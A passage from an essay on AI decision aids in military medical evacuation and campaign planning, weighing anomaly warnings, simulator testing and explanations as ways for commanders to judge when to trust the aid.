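Officers would soon learn to ignore warnings that went off too often. If the software checked each of Jenkins's 50 numbers separately, and each had a 1% chance of looking unusual on an ordinary call, about 40% of ordinary calls would set off at least one warning, assuming the numbers varied independently. Developers can instead check whether the combination of inputs is unusual and tune the threshold, but fewer false alarms usually mean more missed unusual cases.

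The warning also can't reflect facts the software doesn't have. When the enemy leaves the busy sector, the helicopters may be in the same places as before and the queue may look normal for the first few hours. The software gives no warning because every input is familiar, even though the value of cover has fallen. A unit should decide beforehand what officers will do when a warning appears. Going back to closest-available dispatch is an obvious choice for helicopters, because everybody already knows the rule.

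### Whether testing can replace explanation

Some people would argue that commanders should demand better tests instead of better explanations. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder, although nobody fully understands how it works, because trials show that it helps. A commander wants casualties to survive, and a test can measure survival directly. Explanations don't measure it, they take time to read, and in some experiments they made people more willing to accept wrong advice.

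Testing in a simulator is also quick. If an aid gets through 300 randomly chosen trials without a serious failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate in such trials is below about 1%, or about 0.1% after 3,000 trials. A computer might run 3,000 trials overnight, whereas an officer would need 50 hours to study 3,000 explanations for a minute each. If the explanations came from the same mistaken simulator as the policy, reading them would not have protected anyone from the simulator's mistakes.

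Test results apply only to situations like the ones tested. Patients in a good drug trial resemble the patients who later take the drug, but a commander may face an enemy doing something that no tester simulated. If one in 1,000 simulated calls is for a mass-casualty attack, 3,000 trials include only about three such calls, and perhaps none with a damaged hospital. An officer who knows that the busy sector has gone quiet can recognise today as an exception from a sentence such as "this assumes frequent calls from the busy sector", but not from a test record, even a perfect one.

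Defenders of testing can answer that testers could provide that sentence too. Testers could vary the number of calls in the simulator, find that the aid beats current practice only above a certain rate, and show that limit on the screen. The officer would not need to understand value functions. For a known risk like the pace of fighting, this seems at least as good as an explanation, and easier to verify.

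But testers have to know what to vary. Nobody would normally think to test whether a game-playing agent relies on the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues tested this because a saliency map drew their attention to the score. The map couldn't establish what the agent was doing, but without it they might never have run the experiment. An explanation of the helicopter formula could similarly prompt somebody to ask about maintenance, which testers could then add to their trials. Explanations are probably most valuable to testers for this reason, even where officers have no time to use them.

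How much a unit can learn from testing also depends on the decision. An evacuation unit makes many similar dispatches, so it can compare the aid's predictions with what happened and notice within days or weeks that something has changed. CSET's proposal for regular certification suits such a unit well. But the tests have to reflect current conditions in the war, so a unit can't rely on a months-old certificate if knowledge of the situation goes out of date within about a month, as in the example from Walsh and colleagues.

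A commander choosing a course of action for a whole campaign has no such series of similar decisions, because the campaign happens once. The simulator can run the plan thousands of times, but every run uses the same assumptions about the enemy. The staff may know something about this enemy that the developers did not, so here an account of which assumptions favour the recommended plan is worth the time it takes to read.
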